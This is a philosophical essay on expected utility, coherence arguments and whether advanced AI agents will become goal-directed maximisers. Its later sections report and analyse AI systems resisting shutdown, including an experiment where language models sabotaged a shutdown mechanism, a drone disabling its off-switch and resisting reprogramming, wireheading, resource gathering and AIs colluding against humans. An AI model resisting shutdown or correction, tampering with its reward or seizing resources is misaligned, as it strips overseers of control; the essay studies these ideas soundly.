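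Kolodny has to explain why incoherence seems to be a fault if there is no reason to avoid it. On his account, when we tell someone rationality requires something of them, we are pointing out what they already believe they have conclusive reason to do. That belief may be wrong, but they will feel its pressure. This fits people who act against their own judgement, but it fits other cases badly. Suppose a woman knows she should give up her plan to kill her boss, but instead decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry out the plan. She is going against her own view of her reasons. Yet she seems to meet some requirement that she would have failed to meet if she had kept the plan and done nothing about it.

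Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord think we don't need separate requirements of coherence. When someone's attitudes clash, they argue, the person's reasons must fail to support at least one of them, so incoherence is a sign of a substantive mistake. This works well for contradictory beliefs, because the evidence can't adequately support both. The person who picks the beach over equally good mountains, and then never sets off, is a harder case. Their reasons allow them to intend to go to the beach, and also allow them not to set off, so neither is a mistake on its own.

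Sylvan surveys these positions in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* and reports that most philosophers in the debate still treat taking suitable means as a central part of practical rationality. Those who reject this view usually do so because they doubt requirements of coherence in general. Sylvan takes the more unusual position that practical rationality has a structural part that can't be reduced to responding to reasons, but that this part isn't instrumental.

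According to Sylvan, genuine instrumental reasoning starts with an intention to bring something about and ends with an intention to use a means to it, as when someone supports disarmament in order to promote peace. Much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning is different. If I want to respect your privacy, I knock on your door and wait for an answer. Knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in at that moment, rather than a means of causing privacy to be respected more.

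This is right about privacy, and it shows that practical reasoning involves more than finding means to ends. Sylvan also claims that the intentions philosophers usually explain instrumentally are rational because they express what the person values. This claim is harder to believe about disarmament, which may be valuable only for its results. But if Sylvan is right, Nozick was wrong to think that every theory of rationality includes an instrumental part.

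### What a utility function can encode

Parfit's man can have a valid utility function. In the table below, he is planning his week on a Monday. An ordinary person and someone who simply wants to suffer, another of Parfit's cases, are planning the same week.

| | No pain | Mild pain on Wednesday | Agony on Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary person | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Parfit's man | 0 | −1 | 0 |
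| Person who wants pain | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose each of them ranks lotteries by their average utility. All three then satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. We can check independence, the most demanding of the four, by mixing two lotteries A and B with the same third lottery C:

EU(pA + (1 − p)C) − EU(pB + (1 − p)C) = p × [EU(A) − EU(B)]

The terms for C cancel and p is positive, so whatever numbers we put in the table, the agent prefers the mixture containing A exactly when they prefer A to B. The other axioms hold too, because we can always compare two averages, and a suitable mixture of a better and a worse outcome will match anything in between.

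If Parfit's man must choose between certain agony on Tuesday and a 1% chance of mild pain on Wednesday, the agony has an expected utility of 0 for him and the risk has one of −0.01, so he maximises expected utility by choosing the agony. An ordinary person, for whom the agony has an expected utility of −10, takes the risk. Both choices are rational under expected utility theory because each person picks the option with the higher expected utility.

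The axioms rule out some ways of combining ends. For example, someone who wants to keep promises and be comfortable, but won't accept even the smallest extra risk of breaking a promise for any amount of comfort, violates continuity. This person could keep both ends and satisfy the axiom by being willing to accept a tiny risk in exchange for a great deal of comfort. To rule out indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, we would have to add something like Broome's requirements of indifference, and say that a rational person can't care which day a pain falls on.

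So a coherent utility function can represent any of the ends in this dispute, but that doesn't make an end any more reasonable. This is as true of the ordinary person's dread of agony and the mother's concern for her children as it is of strange ends. The function also doesn't show how someone values an end. It can assign a higher number to outcomes in which I knock on your door, but the number would be the same whether I was trying to produce such outcomes or simply respecting your privacy.

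What the rule "maximise expected utility" requires of Parfit's man depends on how we read utility. For a constructivist, it requires only that he be coherent, which he already is, and if Kolodny is right, he may have had no reason to be. For a realist, it requires him to go by the strength of his desires, so a defender of the desire-based theory would advise him to book the operation for Tuesday. Parfit could accept that the utilities describe the man's desires correctly and still advise him to book it for Wednesday.

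## Is an artificial agent's utility function its motive?

Economists infer a person's utilities from the person's choices, so explaining those choices by the utilities is circular. A programmer can instead write an artificial agent's utilities before it makes any choices. If the program then calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest, those utilities do explain its choices. But people also talk about the "utility function" of systems that contain no such numbers. They may mean a signal that engineers used to train the system, or a description that an observer has fitted to its behaviour.

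### Built-in, trained and ascribed utility

Suppose a program stores the utilities from the umbrella table in the first section and reads the chance of rain from the forecast. At 60%, it recommends taking the umbrella, which scores 5, while leaving it scores 4. If we change the stored utility of being dry and free from 10 to 20, leaving the umbrella scores 8, so the program recommends that instead. The stored function is therefore a cause of the program's choices. If a motive is a state that moves an agent to act, this function is a motive, though it doesn't follow that the program feels anything about rain.

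An agent's behaviour still depends on what its built-in utility function measures. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can raise its utility by adding to the register without playing. Researchers call this "wireheading", after rats that kept pressing a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and refused food. Tampering with the register would gain the robot nothing if its utility were the number of games it actually won.

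A robot that can rewrite its own utility function raises a similar problem, because it could give every outcome a million points. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), mentions a solution by Daniel Dewey, which is to score any proposed change with the function the robot has before the change. If that function rewards winning at chess, the robot gains nothing from the rewrite, because it wins no games.

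Engineers don't write a utility function into most modern AI systems. In reinforcement learning, they let a system act, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The reward helps explain the system's behaviour. But the system needn't be pursuing reward, just as a child whose parents praised her for practising the piano needn't be playing for praise.

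Suppose engineers reward a robot for reaching a diamond, and the diamond is always in a green room during training. The robot could learn to pursue any of three things, which lead to different behavior only when the engineers move the diamond.

| What the robot learned to pursue | Where it goes in training | Where it goes if the diamond is in a blue room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamonds | the green room | the blue room |
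| Green rooms | the green room | the green room |
| Reward | the green room | the blue room, or a switch that sends the reward signal directly |

All three robots earn the same reward in training, so we can't tell from their scores what each one is pursuing. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* described the reinforcement learners of its day as agents "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". That description fits the robot in the last row, but training doesn't guarantee that we get that robot.

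According to shard theory, training produces learned habits, or "shards", each of which is strongest in situations like the ones where it used to earn reward. *Is strong coherence anti-natural?* uses this account to argue that people, animals and perhaps learning systems in general don't maximise a single fixed utility function, and that different values influence their decisions in different contexts. A comment in *ricraz's Shortform* calls the theory a big improvement but objects that it doesn't explain how simple rules, such as going to a diamond if one is nearby, turn into shards that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. So shard theory gives a reason to doubt that a trained system pursues reward, but it doesn't explain what a very capable system would pursue instead.

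The same question applies to language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a common way of training them. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and engineers use its predictions to adjust the language model. The second model works like a utility function for the people who made the comparisons. But after training, the language model normally answers questions without using the second model, so we can't assume that the language model is trying to get a high score from it.

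An observer can also ascribe a utility function to a system that contains none and never received a reward. A thermostat behaves as if it assigned a utility of 1 to a room at 20 degrees and 0 to a room at any other temperature. These numbers may help us predict when the heating will come on, but it comes on because a metal strip bends as the temperature changes.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro argued that these differences would eventually disappear in advanced systems, because any system that can improve itself will end up with an explicit utility function. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he said that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. He developed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and in talks from the same period. It goes roughly like this:

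1. A system with goals takes the actions that best achieve them. Improving its own software is usually one of those actions, because it helps with everything the system does afterwards.
2. A careless improvement could change the goals. A system that loves books might turn into one that burns them, which would be a disaster by its present standards. So the system needs a clear statement of its goals before it changes its code, even if its makers left those goals implicit in a complicated algorithm.
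3. Goals conflict. A robot that plays both chess and draughts has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function does this.
4. An agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser can lose resources and get nothing for them. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on the weaknesses that others are exploiting now. A self-improving system can look for every possible weakness and remove the ones that are cheap to fix.
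5. An explicit utility function makes circular preferences impossible and costs little, so the system adopts one.

If this is right, a system whose goals began as a disordered mix of learned habits will end up like the umbrella program, with a function that causes its choices. Omohundro thought the system would then protect the function from almost any change, since a future version with different goals would be bad at achieving the present ones. One exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that makes itself value revenge and lets its rivals know in order to deter them. Omohundro therefore advised designers to choose the utility function at the start rather than leave the system to choose its own. He also expected such systems to defend themselves and gather resources whatever their goals were.

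### A money pump

Step 4 is a coherence argument. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks why an artificial intelligence would care that expected utility is popular with academics. Coherence arguments offer an answer because they rely only on things the agent already cares about.

The simplest example is a "money pump". Suppose an agent prefers a radio to a lamp, a clock to a radio, and a lamp to a clock, and will pay a cent to swap one of these for another it prefers. It starts with a lamp and a dollar.

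| Trade | What the agent has afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None yet | lamp and $1.00 |
| Swaps the lamp and a cent for the radio | radio and $0.99 |
| Swaps the radio and a cent for the clock | clock and $0.98 |
| Swaps the clock and a cent for the lamp | lamp and $0.97 |

The agent has its lamp back and is three cents poorer, although it preferred the result of every trade to what it had before. After 33 rounds, it has the lamp and one cent. In Omohundro's version, the agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it drives in circles and burns fuel without anyone cheating it.

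No sensible utility function produces these trades. An agent that made them in order to increase its utility would need

u(lamp, $0.97) > u(clock, $0.98) > u(radio, $0.99) > u(lamp, $1.00)

so it would have to like the lamp better with less money. An agent that prefers more money to less can't have such a function.

This is a good argument against circular preferences, but an agent needs more than transitive preferences to count as an expected utility maximiser. The sure-loss argument for independence, in which Frieda pays to bind herself to her earlier plan, depends on disputed assumptions about her ends. Completeness and continuity need separate arguments.

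### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's objection is that we can describe any system whatsoever as an expected utility maximiser. Let h be the whole history of the world so far and a an action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system gets 1 at every step by doing what it does anyway, and no other behaviour can score more over the same number of steps. The agent with the lamp gets 3 for each round of trades and would get less if it refused a trade, so by this standard it isn't losing anything. The function also works for Shah's other examples, such as a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

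Earlier, splitting "home" into two outcomes removed the circle in Maurice's preferences. Shah's function also splits outcomes, but as finely as possible. So the claim that an AI system maximises expected utility doesn't by itself imply that the system will plan ahead, resist being switched off, or do anything else in particular.

Shah disputes the inference from intelligence to goals. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he treats the claim that people will build systems with goals as a separate argument that needs its own evidence. He also expects a system that maximises an *explicit* utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. He points out that Omohundro starts by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals. Omohundro's argument may show what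 happens to such a system, but it can't show that an intelligent system has goals.

One reply is to stop counting whole histories as outcomes. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers a simple game in which only the final state has any utility, and each earlier position is worth as much as the best position it can lead to. Coherence then rules out some behavior. For example, a cleaning robot might be able to reach either of two chargers from anywhere in the building, but go to the north charger if it starts in the hall and the south charger if it starts in the kitchen. If only the final location matters, no utility function that ranks one charger above the other fits both choices. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility depends only on how the world is at a single moment. Ours also depends on the past, since someone who cares about keeping promises cares about what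 they said last week.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives another reply, that a system will seem goal-directed whenever an observer finds it useful to model the system as a utility maximiser. Shah's function for the twitching robot is useless for prediction, because we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down. "It is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it helps us predict how a game will end even if we can't predict the moves. Usefulness is a reasonable test of whether an ascribed utility function is informative about a system, though a system can pass it, as the thermostat does, without having anything like a motive.

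Defenders of coherence arguments also say that training would remove strange preferences over histories. If engineers score a system by its results, versions that go round in circles will score worse than versions that don't. This is probably true of many kinds of training, but the argument relies on how engineers build AI systems, and Shah accepts that such arguments can work. The outcome also depends on what the engineers score. If they rewarded each trade instead of the final amount of money, they would get an agent that keeps trading.

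### Coherence on the inside

The AI forecaster Katja Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but says that it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. An observer may be able to describe a system's behaviour as coherent even if the preferences that produced it conflict. If the system or its makers notice the conflict, they have a reason to fix it, and the behaviour will change.

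In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the program was designed to accept every offer, it worked as intended. But if it has separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards.

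Grace also compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving the same way, but we should expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

Grace guesses that a system that resolves conflicts among its preferences will usually end up with a more consistent version of its earlier values. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it might settle on twelve. It is much less likely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will also pursue its goals more effectively, because it no longer works against itself. She therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and at least weakly towards danger.

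Her argument requires a kind of mentalism about machines, because if a program's preferences were only patterns in its choices, there would be no conflict behind those choices to fix. Mentalism is a fair assumption about a program that has separate parts for comparing prices and memberships, but it is harder to know what counts as a preference inside a trained network. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise limits the pressure toward coherence to things that have preferences, and allows that the pressure may be weak. Grace points out that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

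### Do the theorems exist?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks coherence arguments at an earlier point. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. (A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in none.) Thornley went through the theorems they cite and reported in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them says this:

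- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like Savage's, connects axioms to expected utility and doesn't mention losses or exploitation.
- "Dutch book" arguments do say that certain agents will accept bets that lose money for sure, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.
- The "complete class" theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

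He also says that Omohundro's 2007 attempt to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities overlooks completeness. In a talk that year, though, Omohundro defended the assumption that a system can compare all outcomes, because it may have to choose between any two of them. But a system can choose between two outcomes without preferring either, just as the person with no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming could still pick one if they had to.

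Thornley considers a money pump argument against such gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent has a Fabergé egg and has no preference between the egg and its long-lost wedding album, even if the egg were worth a dollar less. It might swap the egg for the album, and then swap the album for the same egg, now worth a dollar less. It would then have something it likes less than what it started with.

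But its preferences never force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer that option to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what trades are coming and can plan for them. The policy would also stop the agent with the lamp from losing money, but only by making it refuse a trade it prefers.

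If an agent can have incomplete preferences without risking a sure loss, we can't infer that a very capable agent will have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The case for the other axioms may also be weaker, because Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for them, in a 2022 book, assume completeness.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic compared Thornley to someone who says there are no impossibility theorems about voting because real elections don't always meet the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. (Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy several attractive conditions at once.) Thornley replied that he was using earlier authors' description of a coherence theorem, and that no theorem fits it. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later stated the underlying claim more precisely and proved that it is false in general.

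A more promising reply is that the policy makes the agent behave as if it now preferred the album to the cheaper egg, so its preferences have become complete in practice. But this apparent preference depends on what the agent owned before. If it had started with the album, it could have swapped the album for the cheaper egg without breaking the policy. We can still fit a utility function to the agent by including its past trades in the outcomes, but that kind of function can be fitted to any behavior.

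### Would advanced AI bother to avoid exploitation?

Omohundro said only that a system would remove its irrationalities if the drawbacks of doing so weren't too great. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that they often would be. He doubts that advanced AI would satisfy all the axioms just to avoid exploitation, because the protection is less valuable than it seems and has greater drawbacks.

To run the money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, have the right goods to trade, and want to exploit the agent. Someone who wants to exploit an agent also has easier ways to do it, which can work even if the agent's preferences are perfectly coherent. Fraudsters lie, governments make threats, and investors profit from knowing more about the market than the person they trade with.

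Making its preferences coherent takes effort that a system could have put into something more useful, such as learning how markets work. Maximising expected utility with a detailed model of the world, or even behaving as if one did, also takes an enormous amount of computing. And a system with circular preferences may prefer not to have a successor without them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences might pay to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original system's preferences.

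Bales points out that company boards face strong competition and still vote in ways that can produce circular preferences. If three directors rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Either these circles rarely cost companies much, or majority voting has advantages that make up for them.

Continuity is a separate problem, because nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate it. Such an agent might pay a cent to reduce the chance of something terrible, however tiny that chance is, which may be unwise but isn't a sure loss.

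Bales concludes only that the risk of exploitation may push advanced systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that come up often. This is more plausible than full convergence, and it is compatible with Grace's view. He also agrees with Shah that knowing a system maximises expected utility gives us no information about its behaviour unless we also know something about its utility function. We have to learn about that function from another source, such as how engineers trained the system.

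### Choosing a different structure

If an advanced agent doesn't have to satisfy the axioms, designers can choose to break one. Benavoli and colleagues propose breaking two. They first consider a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn what the person wants from their choices. If the person can't compare two options but has to pick one, they may pick differently on different days. The person will then look irrational to the robot, which may become less likely to leave decisions to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot to allow for incomplete preferences.

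Their other proposal concerns the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley had shown why this is hard for standard agents. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it, and an agent discerning enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

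Subtracting a large amount of utility for ignoring a shutdown instruction may not be enough to make an agent obey it. If we subtract 1,000, the agent will still ignore the instruction for a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues instead use "lexicographic" utilities, which work like alphabetical order. Each outcome gets two numbers, one for obeying the instruction and one for the task, and the agent compares the second numbers only if the first are tied. So (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000). The agent gets the 1 for following the person's instruction, whether it is to shut down or to stay on.

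Such an agent violates continuity. Let A be obeying and finishing the task, (1, 10), B be obeying without finishing it, (1, 0), and C be disobeying and finishing it, (0, 10). The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C that is as good as B. But any chance of C, however small, lowers the average of the first number below 1, which makes the mixture worse than B. Without any chance of C, the agent gets A, which is better than B.

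Under this structure, however, an agent that ranks gambles by these averages will give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely. It might spend all day checking that its shutdown button works. Designers would have to limit this, perhaps by letting the agent ignore very small probabilities.

Designers can write such a ranking into a program, but training a system to have one is harder. Benavoli and colleagues say that the dependence on the person's instruction is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. They also describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and continued with the tasks.

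Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that is supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message. An observer could ascribe to these models a utility function that ranks finishing the tasks above allowing the shutdown. But if a model's utility depended only on those two outcomes, moving the instruction shouldn't have made a difference.

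## Which economic assumptions enter agent design with utility?

A designer only has to assign numbers to outcomes to give an artificial agent a utility function. The utility maximisers in economic models usually have other features, such as caring only about themselves. An artificial maximiser need not share these features, though it is easy to assume that it must. The table shows which of these features come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and which ones economists add.

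| Assumption | Axiom or addition? | An agent that lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern only for oneself | Addition: outcomes can include anything the agent cares about | The mother who accepts hardships for her children |
| Fixed preferences | Addition: the axioms cover an agent's preferences at one time | A woman who hates opera at twenty and loves it at forty |
| Complete preferences | Axiom | Someone who can't rank Nebraska against Wyoming |
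| A single scale of value | Follows from the axioms, especially completeness and continuity | A program that ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of useful work |
| The individual as the unit of agency | Addition: the axioms apply to anything that has preferences | A family, or a group of programs, with one shared ranking |

An agent with a single scale of value can still have several ends, such as keeping promises and being comfortable.

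Self-concern often enters through how economists describe outcomes. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, points out that in the usual set-up a decision affects only the agent who makes it. To account for harm to other people, he subtracts a term for it, C, so that the agent picks the lottery L with the highest E[U(L) − C(L)]. But the theorem doesn't need this correction. If the agent already cares about that harm, U includes it, and subtracting C counts it twice. If the agent doesn't care, subtracting C gives it a different utility function, which its designer could have written from the start.

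### "Selfish by definition"

PhilGoetz argued in *Rationalists lose when others choose*, a 2009 post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, that being rational can put a person at a disadvantage because employers and lovers prefer people who are irrationally altruistic. He thought this would get worse if brain scans could measure how much weight people give to others' interests, because nobody could fake the result.

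Goetz had originally described rationality as optimising "expected selfish utility". When readers objected, he explained that a maximiser is "selfish by definition, because its utility function is its own". This is the step that Sen criticised as definitional egoism, and the commenters found several problems with it:

- If Goetz meant selfishness in the ordinary sense, his conclusion was obvious, because nobody trusts a person who cares only about himself. But rationality doesn't require anyone to have such a utility function. By the same method, one commenter wrote, he could prove that rationalists can breathe underwater, so long as "rationalist" means "fish".
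- If every maximiser is selfish, then "selfish utility maximizer" is a tautology, and the first word adds no information.
- Two lovers who value each other's utility about as much as their own will each want the other to be *more* rational, because they are pursuing nearly the same thing.

Goetz removed the word and apologised for the confusion, but he still denied that a utility function could be altruistic. An unselfish agent, he wrote, is "one that lets you rewrite its utility function". By that definition, unselfishness depends on whether an agent lets others change its goals, whatever those goals are. A robot that spends all its time feeding the hungry would be selfish if it refused to be reprogrammed.

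Goetz also said that the word didn't matter to his argument, and he was partly right. People who can choose whom to deal with will tend to choose those who favour their interests. But this is selection for certain ends, as Goetz allowed. An employer who could read the weight *w* from the prisoner's dilemma would prefer a worker with *w* = 0.8 to one with *w* = 0. Between two workers with *w* = 0.8, the employer would normally want the one who was better at pursuing it. Goetz's best example is a security clearance, which he would rather give to someone who loves their country emotionally, because a person who loves it for reasons might change sides on learning one new fact. That is a reason to look for people with stable preferences, and the axioms don't guarantee that preferences are stable.

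In the same exchange, Goetz also thought that several agents who maximise the same utility function are parts of a single agent, and that an agent pursuing someone else's goals is "just a subroutine". One commenter replied that he could want to help his spouse achieve her goals without being a subroutine of hers. This seems right, since two agents can share a goal and still disagree about how to reach it. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an AI system and a person with the same tastes may make different decisions because they have different beliefs.

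Goetz expected the pressure against self-interest to be strongest on agents that people build to meet their own needs. So even on his account, designers have little reason to copy the selfish agent from economics.

### Are AIs *Homo economicus*?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the economic agent a few months earlier, in an online debate over how fast AI could improve itself, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models treated AIs as black boxes much like humans, only cheaper.

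Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that people usually make the opposite complaint, that economists' agents aren't human enough. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people are identical, indifferent to risk, immortal and all-knowing, have "selfish material stable desires" and never make mistakes, much as physicists assume frictionless surfaces. Economists do sometimes model altruistic or spiteful people, and Hanson thought the skill was in knowing which details matter. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans.

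Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said AIs are "more like economic agents than humans are", but that Hanson had left out their ability to expand their own brains and redesign their own software. Hanson answered that economists already have detailed models of how products improve, and that these could cover improvements to minds.

Yudkowsky's remark is plausible for some of the assumptions on Hanson's list and not for others. An AI system may well know more than a person and make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't follow that its desires are selfish or material.

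Yudkowsky had written that if humans were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or need vastly more policing, but Hanson thought it would need only somewhat more. Yudkowsky explained that he meant selfish beings with limited attention. He thought AIs that could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code would cooperate much more easily, and he feared that they would work together to cut humans out of the legal system. Even AIs that shared an unselfish goal could do this if human property rights interfered with that goal.

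In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman named the artificial version of the economic agent *machina economicus*. They wrote in *Science* that AI researchers aim to build "the mythical perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics". In *How artificial intelligence is changing economic theory* (Burrows, 2015), Parkes said that AI and economics share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others. He didn't expect perfect rationality in most real settings. Even in poker, after decades of work, researchers had by then solved only a restricted two-player version.

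One of Parkes's examples is a program that buys a house for someone. It repeatedly shows the client two houses and asks which one they prefer, until it can predict what they would want. It could also learn from what the client does every day, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning and Parkes compares to revealed preference. The program may be a very good utility maximiser, but the utilities it maximises represent the client's preferences and needn't include any benefit to the program.

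Naudé expects AI systems to become more like the economic agent, because they face fewer computational limits than people do and can unlearn their biases. His expectation relies on Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems will remove their own irrationalities, which Thornley and Bales have given good reasons to doubt. Naudé also omits the independence axiom when he states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem is false without it, because Buchak's cautious agents can satisfy the other three axioms without maximising expected utility.

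An earlier paper by Naudé (2022), *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from the same model that AI systems pose little threat. Savage thought his theory suited "small worlds", in which it is feasible to look before you leap. Naudé argues that AI systems built on the theory are confined to such worlds, and he calls existential risk from AI "still science fiction". But a program can act in a large world even if its model of that world is poor. AI systems have also changed since Naudé's paper. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe agents that can operate a web browser and carry out software projects with many steps.

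Hadfield and Koh warn economists against simply relabelling the people in their models as AIs. The central theorems about markets concern rational agents who pursue their own interests, but people can choose an AI agent's preferences. Suppose two people each send an agent to divide $100. Each wants a tough negotiator, so each builds an agent that refuses anything under $60. The agents can't agree and both owners get nothing, even though neither agent was pursuing its own interests.

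Owners who care only about their own money can also have good reason to send programs that cooperate. Suppose two programs in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can read each other's source code, and each cooperates only if the other is identical to it. With the payoffs used earlier, each owner gets $3. An owner who secretly switches to a program that always defects gets $1, because the other program detects the difference and defects too.

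It is also debatable whether today's AI agents fit the model. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that they often fit it better than people do, because developers explicitly train them to optimise an objective. The paper may be right about the training, but Hadfield and Koh, who also describe AI agents as optimisers, add that we can't be sure what the agents are optimising.

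### One maximiser, two utility functions

Suppose a program controls a drone that delivers medicine. It has ten units of charge and three options.

| Option | Charge left | People treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at the base | 10 | 0 |
| Fly to the village | 4 | 30 |
| Fly to the town | 1 if it arrives (80%), 0 if it crashes (20%) | 50 if it arrives, 0 if it crashes |

The program calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the highest. If utility is the drone's own charge, the options score 10, 4 and 0.8, so the drone stays at the base. If utility is the number of people treated, they score 0, 30 and 40, so the drone flies to the town. The designer has changed only the line that defines utility. Both versions satisfy the axioms and pursue their ends equally well.

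The designer could also combine the two by setting utility to the drone's charge plus *w* times the number of people treated. The scores are then 10 for staying, 4 + 30*w* for the village and 0.8 + 40*w* for the town. The drone stays at the base if *w* is below 0.2, goes to the village if *w* is between 0.2 and 0.32, and goes to the town if *w* is above 0.32. No value of *w* is the default, and a designer who wants the drone to have some self-concern has to include it in the utility function.

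### How an agent can refer to itself

To maximise its own charge, the program needs a way to identify its own drone. The designer could define utility as "the charge of drone 7" or as "the charge of the drone running this program". In drone 7, both definitions lead to the same choices. But if someone copies the program into drone 8, the first definition makes drone 8 protect drone 7's battery, while the second makes it protect its own. Only the second is self-regarding in general, because it contains a pointer to whichever agent is using it. Defining utility as the number of people treated requires no such pointer.

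Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions, such as the reward signals it receives.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world, and its designer includes a detailed description of the agent from the start.
- It begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

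Dai thinks people can't have started out with the second design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One commenter replied that an agent can point to itself without a description. He compared this to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data in a file. The number picks out different data if we move it to another computer, but the same data if we move the whole computer.

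This kind of pointer can make an agent's values unstable. In an example from the discussion, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to become both copies, so it wants the chooser to choose the two units for the other copy. Afterwards, "me" refers only to the chooser, who takes the one unit. The egoist therefore has a reason to change its values before the copying. Dai suggests that an AI of the third type would freeze its present values, whereas a person might decide that the narrowing of their concern had been a mistake and try to undo it. Someone who undid it completely would no longer be selfish.

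Another commenter asked about a selfish agent that writes an AI to look after it. The AI would care about its maker, and could even have the same utility function, but it wouldn't be selfish, because its maker is someone else. To tell whether a utility function is selfish, we have to know who is using it.

### Unselfish agents that gather resources

An agent with no self-regard can still be harmful. Suppose the unselfish drone can take a spare battery from the storeroom, which would let it reach both the town and the village for certain and treat 80 people. It takes the battery, because 80 is more than 40. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that a technician will switch the drone off before it leaves. This lowers the expected number of people treated to 60, and disabling the switch would restore it to 80. If the drone's utility counts only the people treated, it disables the switch, even though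 it places no value on its own survival.

This is Omohundro's argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and protect itself. In Nick Bostrom's well-known version, which Naudé recounts, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, though, like the drone, it isn't greedy for itself.

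We can still tell such an agent apart from a selfish one. Suppose a newer drone could treat 90 people if it had this drone's batteries. The unselfish drone would give up its batteries and stop working, while a drone that values its own charge would refuse. But the unselfish drone would resist a technician who wanted to reprogram it to deliver parcels, because then nobody would get any medicine.

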